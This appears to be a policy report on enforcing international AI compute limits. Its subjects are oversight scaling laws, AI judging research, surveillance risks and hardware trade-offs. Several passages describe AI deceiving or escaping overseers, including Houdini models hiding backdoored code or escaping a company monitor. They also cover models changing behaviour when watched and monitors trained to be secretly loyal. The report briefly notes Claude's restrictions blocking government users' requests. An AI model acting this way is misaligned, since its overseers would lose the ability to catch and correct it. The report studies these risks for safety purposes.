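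Inspectors can easily get new evidence about a data centre by going there and counting the chips, but new evidence about a person whose messages look suspicious is harder to get. Investigators would have to search the person's devices, question colleagues or keep watching. In the example, they would do this to about 100 innocent people even if the reviewer performed exactly as specified. A government that repeated the exercise every month could investigate more than 1,000 innocent people a year to find ten violators.

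### How oversight weakens as the gap grows

The 99 percent detection rate also assumes that real violators behave like the ones in the tests. Real violators will try to behave differently to avoid detection, and they may have AI to help them. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much worse oversight gets as the overseer becomes less capable relative to the AI it oversees.

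"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" tested language models of different abilities in four games. In each game, a "Guard" tries to catch, judge or contain an opponent called the "Houdini". The paper rated the players on the Elo scale from chess. If the Guard's rating in a game is *G* and the Houdini's is *H*, the Guard's chance of winning is 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)), so a player 400 points ahead should win ten games out of eleven. The paper measured general ability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers, and calculated how much a model's skill at each game rose with its general ability.

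| Game | The Houdini's role | The Guard's role | Who gains more from general ability | Oversight success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | A secret killer among the players | Five villagers who try to identify the killer | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | Two debaters who defend opposite answers | A judge who picks the right answer | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A programmer who hides a harmful change | A reviewer who looks for it | Houdini | 10.0% |
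| Wargames | An AI that tries to escape from a company | The company's monitor | Guard | 9.4% |

The percentages were calculated from the fitted curves, since nobody played games in this form. They describe "nested" oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which checks the next, until the chain reaches a model 400 points above the first. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Engels and colleagues chose the number of steps with the best odds. By their model, a weak monitor that checked the strongest AI directly would do no better. A judge who guesses in Debate is right half the time, which makes that result less impressive than it looks.

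These success rates are low and fall further as the gap widens. But there are good reasons not to apply them directly to a treaty. The games are simple, and the researchers told the models to be deceptive instead of training them to be. In Wargames, another language model decided whether the AI had escaped. The Backdoor Code result is especially hard to interpret. More capable models were better at writing changes that worked, but no better at getting those changes past the reviewer. Even the strongest Houdinis won only about half their games against the weakest Guards.

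### When a gap stops mattering

Engels and colleagues explain when extra ability stops helping, which is the most useful part of their work for compute limits. In their model, a player's skill at a task is flat until the player is capable enough to attempt it, then rises with general ability, and levels off once the player performs almost perfectly. For example, two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, even if one is far more intelligent. The researchers tested the idea on a game in which players take turns adding a number from one to four to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. AI models wrote programs to play it, and the programs stopped improving once the models had found the winning strategy.

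As in noughts and crosses, extra intelligence doesn't help with most checks on chips, because ordinary software already does them as well as a superintelligent program could. Where ability does matter, it may matter much less than in a game of deception. If it matters only a quarter as much, a 400-point gap in general ability becomes a 100-point gap in the task, and the weaker side wins 36 percent of the time instead of 9 percent. If the task also gives the monitor a 500-point head start, the weaker monitor wins about 91 percent of the time. Engels and colleagues recommend looking for tasks like this, where the overseer starts with an advantage and the opponent gains little from being smarter.

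People are harder to monitor than chips because they can lie and prepare for questions. Of the four games, Mafia is probably the most like an interview with an engineer. In Mafia, the Guards gained more from extra ability than the killer did, which mildly favours inspectors who can upgrade their AI.

### Who or what is on the other side

A person who uses permitted AI is the easiest of these opponents to match, because inspectors can use the same model. Inspectors would be at a disadvantage only if they tried to save money by having a small model read records that a much stronger one helped to write. For data centres, they can afford the stronger model. Using Claude Fable 5.2 instead of a small model to read the records of all 2,200 large sites would raise the cost from $800,000 to about $64 million a year. That is a lot for software, but probably little compared with the cost of guarding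 the sensors and paying the inspectors.

A state that has secretly trained a stronger model is more dangerous, but it can do this only if monitoring has already failed once. The AI Futures Project put the chance of an undetected project reaching the level of top human experts before 2040 at about 10 percent under Plan A. Such a model could help a government keep its false accounts consistent and prepare its officials for inspections, but it couldn't change how many chips a factory had shipped before the project began or stop a data centre from giving off heat. The longer a limit lasts, the more inspectors should therefore rely on physical evidence and old records that both sides already hold, rather than on documents and interviews.

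The gap matters most when the monitored system is itself a powerful AI, because an AI, unlike a chip with a meter attached, may recognise that it is being monitored and change its behaviour. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reports that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, in some respects faster than the institute had expected.

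This is a bigger problem for Plan A than for the draft treaty from Scher and colleagues. Plan A lets legal AI reach the level of top human experts in 2035 and depends on inspectors to keep those systems from working for a covert project. An inspector could use an equally capable AI as the monitor, but would then need a reason to trust it, which is the problem nested oversight is meant to solve. The draft treaty bans large training runs, so inspectors would mostly deal with AI no more capable than today's. A strict limit requires more monitoring of chips and researchers, but leaves fewer powerful AIs to oversee.

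### Years of oversight

Engels and colleagues point out that small risks add up when oversight has to succeed repeatedly. If oversight fails with probability *p* each year and any failure is permanent, the chance of still being in control after *t* years is (1 − *p*)^*t*. At a 5 percent yearly risk, that chance is 60 percent after ten years and 21 percent after thirty. A limit that lasts for decades therefore needs much better oversight than a short one. The 5 percent is only an illustration, since nobody has a reliable estimate for a real AI system.

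The same arithmetic favours the inspectors when they can miss a violation one month and still catch it later. A covert project needs years to gather chips and train a model. A monitor with only a 10 percent chance of noticing it each month would have a 92 percent chance of noticing it within two years, if each month's chance were independent of the others. A weak monitor can therefore be good enough to find a hidden data centre but useless for overseeing a powerful AI that needs to get past it only once. The inspectors lose most of this advantage if the same deception works every month, so they should vary what they look at.

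### Can AI judge research?

A monitor can fall short even without a capability gap. Some rules need an inspector who can tell whether a piece of research is dangerous, and today's best models may be poor at this even when nobody is trying to deceive them. Both the draft treaty and Plan A would restrict some research. A model can easily recognise a paper on training over slow internet connections, but deciding what to do about a method that makes AI cheaper to run and might, with a few changes, also make it cheaper to train is harder.

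There seems to be no published test of whether AI can tell permitted research from banned research. The nearest evidence comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which tested whether models can tell good proposals for AI safety research from weaker ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, many of them in answer to questions based on real projects. Experienced researchers scored each proposal from one to five, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and about which the researchers felt strongly.

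Another human researcher would agree with the preferred choice an estimated 77 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model in the test, agreed 60 percent of the time. Almost all the models scored close enough to 50 percent that they might have been guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. General ability evidently doesn't guarantee a good score on this test.

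The test is too small to rank the models, since each score could be off by about ten percentage points in either direction. The models may also have been weak at comparing proposals that answer the same question. Fable 5 got 69 percent right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, so it apparently got most of the other 18 wrong. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that on same-question pairs, models pay too much attention to how well each proposal answers the question. That might be fairly easy to correct. A commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion of each proposal.

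Human researchers did not agree much either before they discussed the proposals. Their preferences matched an estimated 53 percent of the time, hardly better than chance. After discussion, the preferences they held with strong confidence matched 68 percent of the time. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the proposal. American and Chinese inspectors would probably start with at least as much disagreement, and their governments would give them reasons not to resolve it. A treaty could include a similar discussion stage, but human experts might still apply a vague ban on dangerous research inconsistently.

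Models do much better when an experiment can settle the question. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark from P-Zero Research, tests how well models design experiments and learn from the results on eight open-ended AI research problems. It measures how much computing power a model needs to match the best score from at least two human experts on each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing power as the experts, at about a thirtieth of the cost per attempt. The 95 percent interval for this advantage is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times, but even the low end is above the human baseline.

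This suggests that an AI reviewer would be more useful if inspectors let it test a new method on a small scale and measure how much compute the method saves, instead of asking for its opinion. But some methods save more compute in larger runs, as the switch to transformers did, so a small test could miss them. The inspectors would also be doing the research that the treaty forbids, and they would have to keep the results secret.

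An AI reviewer also has to tell inspectors what matters in a long document. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of its staff. The models struggled to pick out key findings, and they preferred their own work to better work by people. That preference could be a serious problem if researchers used AI to write the documents that an AI reviewer assessed.

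All of this evidence is indirect. Judging whether a safety proposal is promising differs from judging whether a project breaks a rule, and a precise rule would make the second task much easier. But the people who wrote the proposals in *TASTE* had no reason to hide anything, while people doing banned research would try to make it look harmless. For now, the sensible conclusion is that AI could separate obvious cases from doubtful ones, which panels of human experts would have to decide.

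### After the alarm

A correct alarm doesn't help if nobody acts on it. In February 2026, a ChatGPT user killed eight people in Canada. OpenAI had banned the user's account months earlier for posts that described gun violence, and some employees who debated whether to alert the police saw the posts as a sign of possible real violence, according to a report quoted in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. The company's leaders decided that the activity did not meet their threshold of a credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm. After the shooting, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI executives to Ottawa to discuss when the company should report users to the police.

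A more capable monitor would probably have made little difference, because the case had already reached people with the power to act. The decision is also easier to criticise in hindsight. Most people who write about violence never commit any, and a company with as many users as OpenAI would flood the police with false reports if it passed on every disturbing conversation. A high threshold is one way to limit the false alarms that come from watching so many people, but it leaves some real cases unreported.

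A treaty body would face fewer alarms, but acting on one could start an international crisis. It would also need a different threshold, because a covert project may not look close to success until it has succeeded. Missing chips and odd power readings would accumulate over months, and each might have an innocent explanation.

One critic of Plan A considers human conduct, rather than technology, its weakest point. Somebody has to decide whether a discrepancy in the chip count is an accounting error or part of a covert project. The critic notes that in the plan's own failure scenarios, the monitoring generally works, but the people in charge explain the evidence away. Regulators defer too much to the companies they oversee, officials approve systems whose risks they underestimate, or a leader decides to race ahead. The threat to destroy a cheat's data centres may deter deliberate cheating,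 but it doesn't stop officials from interpreting the evidence to fit what they want to believe.

Another critic compares Plan A with nuclear deterrence, which works partly because radar can detect a missile launch and each side knows the other would see one. Deterrence would be much weaker, the critic argues, if the only warning came from a panel of experts notorious for disagreeing. The critic also objects that the plan has no real procedure for disputes between governments. In the plan's scenario, whether a disputed training practice is acceptable depends on what most countries think, weighted by their bargaining power. A Plan A co-author replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal, but argued that bargaining over shared evidence would still improve on the present situation.

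The rivalry between the two governments may be a better safeguard than anyone's good conduct. If an alarm concerns a Chinese data centre, Chinese officials may want to explain it away, but American officials will probably take it seriously. As long as both see the same evidence, neither can quietly ignore it. However, one side might exaggerate a weak alarm to gain an advantage. Rivalry also doesn't help when both governments want to ignore a violation, for example because their leading companies have both slightly exceeded the limit and neither wants to stop.

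A treaty can make the first decision easier by attaching a small, automatic consequence to each kind of alarm. If a certain number of missing chips always led to a surprise visit within three days, nobody would have to accuse anyone or judge anyone's intentions before sending inspectors. The inspectors could then collect more evidence before their governments had to make a serious decision, whereas OpenAI's leaders had to choose between calling the police and doing nothing beyond banning the account. Automatic visits work well for data centres but much less well for people, because a surprise visit to somebody's home is never a small consequence.

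### Where the monitor has to be nearly as capable

Ordinary software is enough for the exact checks on chips, and a small model can do the first reading of records if something more reliable checks what it flags. A monitor needs to be nearly as capable as what it watches when it has to find training disguised in unfamiliar code, question people who have prepared with the best legally permitted AI, or oversee an AI that can do expert research. For new research ideas, even a monitor as capable as the best current models may not be good enough, and human experts would have to share the work.

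## Can the monitoring be kept from being turned on the public?

A government that can check every data centre for forbidden training already has much of what it needs to check what its citizens say. Watching a whole population used to take so many people that some of them could obstruct it. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 employees and more than 150,000 informants for 16 million people. The earlier estimate for reading everyone's messages implies that about 50 H100s could do this today for a country of that size.

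### Repression with fewer people

People who carry out repression can refuse orders, leak what they know or turn on the ruler. In October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the police and soldiers waiting for them did not shoot. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. The political scientist Milan Svolik found that regime insiders removed about two thirds of the dictators who lost power unconstitutionally in the decades after the Second World War.

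In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman consider what would happen if rulers no longer needed these people. By AGI they mean AI that can do nearly all the work people do, including that of soldiers, police and civil servants. A regime could store its aims digitally and copy them without errors. Its AI officials would not die or fight over the succession, and copies could check each other for faults. They conclude that a regime with no powerful rivals could pursue the same aims for millions of years, which they call lock-in. They claim only that this would be technically possible, and they assume that engineers can make AI reliably pursue the aims they give it.

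In 2025, *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, applied similar reasoning to the near future. A head of state could use AI that obeys one person to replace officials who might refuse an illegal order. Someone inside an AI company could train a model to be secretly loyal to them, and a government might then install it without knowing. A secret loyalty would be especially dangerous in a monitor, which could report every hidden data centre except the one owned by the person it was loyal to.

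A monitor much weaker than AGI replaces only some of the people a regime needs. It can read messages and list suspects, but police still have to make the arrests. A limit that keeps AI less capable than a competent official would therefore prevent the extreme outcome in *AGI and Lock-in*, as long as the limit lasted. But the people who read messages are also a check on the state, because they know whom it is watching. Edward Snowden could expose the US National Security Agency's programmes in 2013 because he worked on its systems. If software does the reading, fewer people will know enough to expose such programmes.

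Some scholars doubt that AI makes rulers safer. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that it will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because a state can't jail a disobedient AI agent, "machine loyalty" is not loyalty in any human sense, and automation will leave many citizens unemployed and angry. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) adds that AI makes the state more capable but leaves its rulers dependent on AI agents and the companies that provide them. These are real weaknesses for a regime that hands whole ministries to AI, but they matter much less for one that only wants messages sorted. A small model running on the regime's own machines has little opportunity to disobey, and no provider can withdraw it.

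The danger extends beyond dictatorships. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) cites the international market in surveillance technology as evidence that other kinds of government adopt the same practices.

### Powers that outgrew their purpose

Governments have often found new uses for surveillance that they introduced for a narrow purpose. In 2020 Singapore's government promised to use its TraceTogether system only to trace people's contacts during the Covid-19 pandemic. But the promise did not override an existing criminal law that let the police obtain the data. In January 2021 the government told parliament about this power and said the police had already used it in a murder case. After public anger, parliament restricted police use of the data to seven categories of serious crime.

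In the United States, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad, which include many conversations with Americans. A court opinion released in 2023 described about 278,000 improper FBI searches of this data. The people searched for included protesters arrested in 2020 and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. After the FBI tightened its rules, its searches for Americans' data fell by more than 90 percent in a year, so internal rules can make a large difference. But the misuse had gone on for years before the public learned of it.

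China's health codes are the closest precedent for an AI inspector that returns only a verdict. During the pandemic an app showed each person a green, yellow or red code, and people with red codes could not travel or enter many buildings. In June 2022 officials in Zhengzhou gave red codes to 1,317 customers of banks that had frozen their savings, many of whom had planned to protest. A guard who checked a code saw only its colour, but that was enough to stop the protesters. The authorities later punished five officials.

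Arms inspections have also served other purposes. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the United Nations' weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military.

These examples don't show how often surveillance spreads beyond its original purpose, because powers that stay within their purpose rarely make the news. Nuclear inspectors have visited power stations for decades without becoming a police force. But a chatbot service's records would be very useful for finding a government's critics, while the inspectors' uranium measurements are of no use for that.

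### The dispute over Claude

In 2026 the US government and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, fought over who sets the limits on such uses. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the dispute, with dates taken from a court opinion. Anthropic's contracts barred the Defense Department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that kill without human control. In January Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered that its AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and it refused on February 26.

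Anthropic's chief executive argued in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the law was too weak a limit. He noted that the government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may be harmless alone, but AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A department limited to lawful uses could therefore do a great deal of surveillance that Congress never considered when it wrote the law.

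The department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that Amodei said the government had never given to an American company. In early March it ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate exclusion made under a different law. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it.

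The government has a reasonable argument too. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the majority's view that the president and the secretary, rather than a company, must balance the risks. Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. Voters can remove a president, but they have no such power over a company's chief executive. The dispute also concerned contract terms, and it doesn't prove that the department planned to use Claude to watch Americans.

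A supplier's refusal to support a monitoring system gives the public little protection, because a government that loses one supplier can quickly find another. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that even Judge Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude and choose another product. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, whatever the terms, within hours of Anthropic's punishment.

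### What each safeguard prevents

A verdict-only inspector is an AI that reads private data, gives an answer from a fixed set and then erases what it read. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* cites a protocol called Agentic Witnessing, in which a language model examines files and may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". A choice between four answers carries two bits of information, so a single reply can't reveal a trade secret or a customer's medical history. Another prototype, built on Claude, also returns its confidence and the evidence behind its verdict, which helps people check its work but reveals more information.

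The protection depends on what the inspector is asked, and about whom. If it is asked whether each of ten million people has criticised the government, the yes-or-no answers fit in just 1.25 megabytes. That file would be a complete list of the government's critics, even though the inspector had released nothing they wrote.

Structured transparency is a broader way to control who learns what. Andrew Trask and colleagues proposed it in 2020 because a person who hands over a copy of some information can't control what the recipient does with it. They divide the control of an information flow into five parts, which apply to data centres roughly as follows:

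| Part | What it guarantees | Example in a data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Nobody sees the data during processing | Inspection happens in a sealed room |
| Output privacy | The answer doesn't reveal more than agreed | The inspector returns only a verdict |
| Input verification | The data is genuine | Hashes match the recorded traffic |
| Output verification | The answer is correct | Several machines reach the same verdict |
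| Flow governance | Nobody can change the arrangement alone | Both states approve any new inspection program |

Most of the technical work on AI verification concerns the first four parts, which make an inspection private and accurate whatever its target. Only flow governance limits who can change the target.

Retention rules limit how far back a search can go. An inspector that erases everything solves only part of the problem, because under *A system overview* the operator keeps the readable traffic for as long as inspectors may want to challenge it, and the inspectors' hashes would be useless without that record. The design also lets inspectors search old records with newer software, so that a cheat can't know which tricks a future program will recognise. The same feature would let a future government search for speech that was legal when someone wrote it. An earlier rule for US civilian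 agencies set a short period, requiring them to keep full recordings of network traffic for 72 hours at its highest level of security logging. A treaty could choose a similar period for customers' conversations, but inspectors would then have only three days to pick their samples. Plan A would go further and stop companies from storing consumers' conversations, a ban that would be hard to combine with the record inspectors need.

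If both rival states can examine the equipment, neither can secretly change how it works. In the sealed room that *A system overview* proposes, the parties' separate machines must agree on every verdict, and they could also be set to run only programs that both sides have signed. But the design only protects states from each other. Its threat model treats a government and all its domestic companies as one party, so nobody in the system represents a citizen whom both states want to watch.

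Public research records reduce the need for secret inspectors. The blog Planned Obsolescence supports Plan A's proposal to open nearly all AI research to the public, apart from model weights and customers' data. METR, where the blog's author works, had to negotiate with companies over every piece of information in a recent risk report, and for months only a small group inside METR could discuss the evidence. With open records, rival companies' researchers could spot violations, and it would be much harder to give a model secret loyalties. However, companies would lose extremely valuable secrets, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. The public still couldn't see what inspectors do with customers' data unless the inspectors' programs and instructions were public too.

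Courts and legislatures can forbid a use altogether, but they often act late. The US government began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk after the attacks of September 2001. After Snowden's leak, a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the law had never authorised this, and Congress ended the programme that year. Secret surveillance is also hard to challenge in court, even when it may be illegal. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to Section 702 because the people who brought it could not show that the government had intercepted their messages.

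### One more category

Suppose a government already runs verdict-only inspectors in every data centre to look for forbidden training and dangerous uses of AI. It now asks that they also look for banned political speech.

Turning the monitoring on the public would not need new hardware. *A system overview* requires that inspectors be able to adapt the screening to new rules by changing the software. Its illustrative list of banned uses already includes covert influence campaigns run with AI, and an inspector can't recognise those without reading political messages. A minister could present a new category of banned use as a small clarification of that one.

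Sampling would give critics some protection at first. If the inspectors read one output in 1,000, a person who has ten forbidden conversations a week with a chatbot has about a 41 percent chance that at least one will be read within a year. But whoever runs the monitoring could raise the sampling rate by changing a setting, and a single rack of 72 chips running a small model could read the daily messages of about 25 million people.

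| Safeguard | Effect on the new category |
|---|---|
| Verdict-only answers | None |
| Inspectors that erase what they read | None |
| Short retention by the operator | Protects old conversations, but not new ones |
| Equipment that both states examine | Reveals a secret change |
| New programs need both states' signatures | Stops it within the shared system, unless the rival agrees |
| Public research records | None, unless they include the inspectors' instructions, in which case they reveal it |
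| A supplier's contract terms | Delay it until the government finds another supplier |
| Independent courts and a legislature | Can stop it once they know about it |

Verdict-only answers don't protect the public here, because the verdict is what the government wants. When the inspector finds a violation, the system can release the hash of the offending data. Even if the inspector reveals nothing else, the operator can match that hash to its records and then to a customer's account, and the government can order the operator to hand over the customer's name.

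A rival's veto is a real constraint, since neither Washington nor Beijing would want the other to change shared equipment as it liked. But protecting citizens is only a side effect of the veto, and the two governments might trade approval of each other's lists of banned speech. A government could also leave the shared inspectors alone and order its companies to run a second program on the same records. Foreign inspectors might notice the extra machines, but a treaty about AI training would give them no reason to object.

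That leaves the courts and the legislature, which can act only if they know about the change. A public list of the inspectors' instructions would help them a great deal. Anyone could check that the hash of the program in use matched the published one, and a person prosecuted for a flagged conversation could point to the category it was flagged under. In the United States, a court would very probably strike down a ban on political speech under the First Amendment. In a country without independent courts, publishing the list would warn people to be careful, and the government might welcome that. Of these safeguards, only a foreign veto could stop the category there, and the government can get around it.

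Another option is to keep speech from reaching the inspectors at all. A power meter can't be used to search for political opinions, whoever controls it, because its readings contain no speech. Limits on traffic between racks have the same advantage. Inspectors could rely on these measures for customers' computing, and use programs that read text only on the code and purchase records of registered companies. They would lose some ability to detect banned uses of permitted models, but that seems a reasonable tradeoff for a treaty that mainly restricts training.

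### Are weaker monitors safer in a state's hands?

Experts can examine a simple monitor much more thoroughly than a frontier model. The classifier that Rahman and Tajdari built to recognise training uses 400 decision trees and nine readings from a chip. Two rival governments could study every tree, run identical copies and agree never to add further readings. Justice Department lawyers in the Anthropic case described AI models as "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Defense Department could not evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. Nobody fully understands a small language model either, but testing one takes fewer resources, and a hidden loyalty can do less damage in a system that can't plan.

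A weak monitor also can't command a police force or run a ministry, so a ruler who wants to act on its reports still needs officers who might refuse. A government that acquired AI as capable as top human experts for monitoring would have something close to the loyal workforce that *AI-Enabled Coups* warns about.

The case against is that mass surveillance doesn't take very capable AI. In 2017 Chinese police in Xinjiang, a region with a large Muslim minority, used a data system that flagged people for reasons such as using an unusual amount of electricity. According to a leaked police bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" camps and arrested another 706. Even the smallest language models on sale in late 2026 understand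 text far better than the software of that time. The system did depend on a large police force, which carried out the detentions.

A repressive state can also tolerate errors that would ruin a treaty. The monitor in the earlier example wrongly flagged 10,000 people out of ten million. A government that wants to frighten its critics can question all 10,000, and many others may keep quiet because they know it could happen to them. Weak AI has difficulty judging intent, which limits its use for monitoring a treaty but hardly affects its use for censorship.

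Stronger models may have one advantage, because a company can train them to refuse. Claude's restrictions hindered government users, whereas a small model with public weights has no supplier to object. This advantage disappears if the state obtains the weights, since it can then retrain the model to stop refusing.

The argument for weaker monitors is therefore sound for devices that only measure power, traffic or timing, but poor for small language models that read what people write. A government with only the measuring devices would have to build a separate system to find its critics. It could afford one, but it would first have to obtain people's messages, and it could not pass the project off as monitoring under an AI treaty.

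## Is it better to restrict hardware or to watch its use?

A government can enforce a limit on AI training by restricting who owns powerful hardware or by watching what the owners do with it, and the more it does of one, the less it needs of the other. If anyone can buy a single machine that can train a forbidden model, inspectors have to know what every such machine is running. If the training takes a thousand machines, they only have to notice people who collect that many. If everyone has stopped making such machines, inspectors can watch a few factories without monitoring what people compute.

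### How much hardware can go unwatched?

Suppose the world has *H* H100-equivalents and a cheat needs *T* of them to build something dangerous. In the worst case, one cheat controls every chip whose location and use the inspectors don't know. The inspectors therefore have to account for at least a fraction 1 − *T*/*H* of the total.

If *T* is 500,000, the size of the covert project in Plan A's scenario, inspectors could lose track of half of the H100-equivalents in a world with 1 million. They could lose track of 1 percent in a world with about 50 million, a rough figure for the end of 2026, and only one in 120,000 in a world with the 60 billion that Plan A reaches in 2034.

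*T* falls as algorithms improve. It may also rise with *H*, depending on what people fear. If they fear that one country will get far ahead of the others, the danger depends on the secret project's share of the world's computing power, so more hidden hardware is tolerable when there is more legal hardware. If they fear that any superintelligence might escape control, wherever it is built, legal hardware makes hidden hardware safer only by giving everyone else AI that might help contain the damage. Much of the disagreement between supporters of Plan A and supporters of a shutdown seems to come from this difference.

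### When restrictions don't reduce the watching

A ban on hardware that people already own creates a black market, which the police have to watch. If governments bought back 99 percent of 50 million H100-equivalents, 500,000 would remain in private hands, and their price would rise as the legal supply disappeared. Finding this hardware would take informers, customs searches and raids on warehouses. Smugglers have already moved hundreds of thousands of AI chips into China, even though buyers there could still get weaker chips legally.

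A black market in chips should be easier to control than one in drugs, because nobody can make advanced chips in a small workshop. If factories stop making them, the supply shrinks as existing chips break. A limit on production therefore needs much less policing than a ban on possession, especially if it starts before many people own the chips.

Better defences also weaken the trade-off, because a limit then has to provide less protection. If vaccines arrived faster and software had fewer flaws, people who misused unwatched hardware would do less harm, so society could leave more of it unwatched. One of Plan A's authors thinks the plan would still work reasonably well without its ban on new open-weight models. A defender of the plan accepted that terrorists would probably use such models to engineer pandemics eventually, but thought the defences built in the early 2030s might prevent the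 worst outcomes.

Restricting hardware can increase monitoring. People who can't own a powerful computer have to rent one, and whoever runs a rented machine can usually find out what it is doing. Several readers of *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* objected on these grounds. One already saw a trend towards leaving individuals with just enough hardware to connect to the cloud, where a few companies control access to the rest. The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues would allow some private use, since 16 H100s have enough memory to run a model with a trillion parameters. But they cost about $500,000, so a medium-sized company could keep its AI use private but a household could not.

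Another reader would accept only rules that never restricted what a person could run from an ordinary American wall socket. Such a socket can supply about 1.4 kilowatts continuously, enough for one H100 with its share of cooling. If chips became 1.4 times as efficient each year, the same socket would support about 29 H100-equivalents after ten years. A government that granted a right to use whatever the socket can power would therefore be letting people own more and more computing power, and would eventually have to watch homes or accept the risk.

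### Four packages

Nearly every proposal combines some restriction on hardware with some monitoring of its use. At one extreme, governments could let anyone buy any amount of hardware and then inspect how it is used. Plan A lets the amount of hardware grow, keeps it in registered data centres and slows algorithmic progress. A variant would hold hardware roughly constant and let algorithms advance. The AI Futures Project acknowledges in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* that this variant would be easier to enforce.

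The last package is a shutdown. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, argues in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* (2026) that society can stop AI but has to target the chips. He proposes that governments get rid of AI chips and the factories that make them.

| | Free hardware, monitored use | Plan A | Limited compute, advancing algorithms | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
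| Hardware allowed | Any amount | 60 billion H100-equivalents by 2034, in registered data centres | About as much as when the limit begins | Few or no AI chips |
| Who is watched | Data centres and cloud customers, and eventually home users | Chip makers, buyers, data centres and AI companies | The same, plus researchers who know secret algorithms | Chip makers and their former engineers, and perhaps AI researchers |
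| What the monitor reads | Programs, traffic and perhaps prompts | Training code, traffic and much of the business use of AI | Chip counts and training code | Factory and equipment records |
| Benefits given up | Privacy | New open-weight models, trade secrets and some speed | Much of the growth from cheap AI, and some safer but less efficient designs | Most present and future uses of AI |
| If the arrangement collapses | A race can start at once | A very fast race, unless the two sides destroy their data centres | A race on limited hardware, with better algorithms | Years of rebuilding, but a hidden project might be ahead |

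Unrestricted hardware with monitored use is the least stable of the four packages. It puts no limit on *H*, so the inspectors' task grows every year, and monitoring has to extend into homes once home computers are powerful enough. The other three packages all restrict something besides use, and their supporters mostly disagree about which restriction would hold.

### Compute that could be redirected

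Tom Davidson's main worry about Plan A is that it would fill the world with hardware that someone could quickly put to dangerous use. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, he compares this to stopping a fire at the city gates and then building huge structures out of dry wood to study it. The fire stands for an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI faster and faster.

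Under Plan A, the world's computing power grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040. Davidson reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would therefore take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033 (5² = 25 times faster), and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040 (5⁴ = 625 times faster).

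These times depend heavily on the factor of five. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* gives a best guess of six for this factor, with an 80 percent interval from 3.5 to 8. Over that range, the year shrinks to between six days and a month in 2033, and to between two hours and two and a half days in 2040. Nobody has tested whether the relationship holds across a 10,000-fold increase, and it may well not hold, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

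Algorithms would accumulate too. Companies could research methods that the participating governments then banned, and since the research is public, a government that broke the deal could use all the banned methods at once. More countries and companies would also have enough hardware to try this.

The extra hardware therefore requires monitoring that is faster as well as more complete. Inspectors who have a year to notice an intelligence explosion can visit once a month. If they have two weeks, they need to detect it and persuade a government to act within days. If they have a day, only automatic monitoring would be fast enough. A classifier that reads a power meter could raise an alarm in time, but people would have little time to investigate it.

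How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without the deal. Davidson notes that if an intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone, making it faster can't add much danger. But if a shortage of computing power would have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10 percent, building all that hardware and then losing control of it could be far worse than doing nothing.

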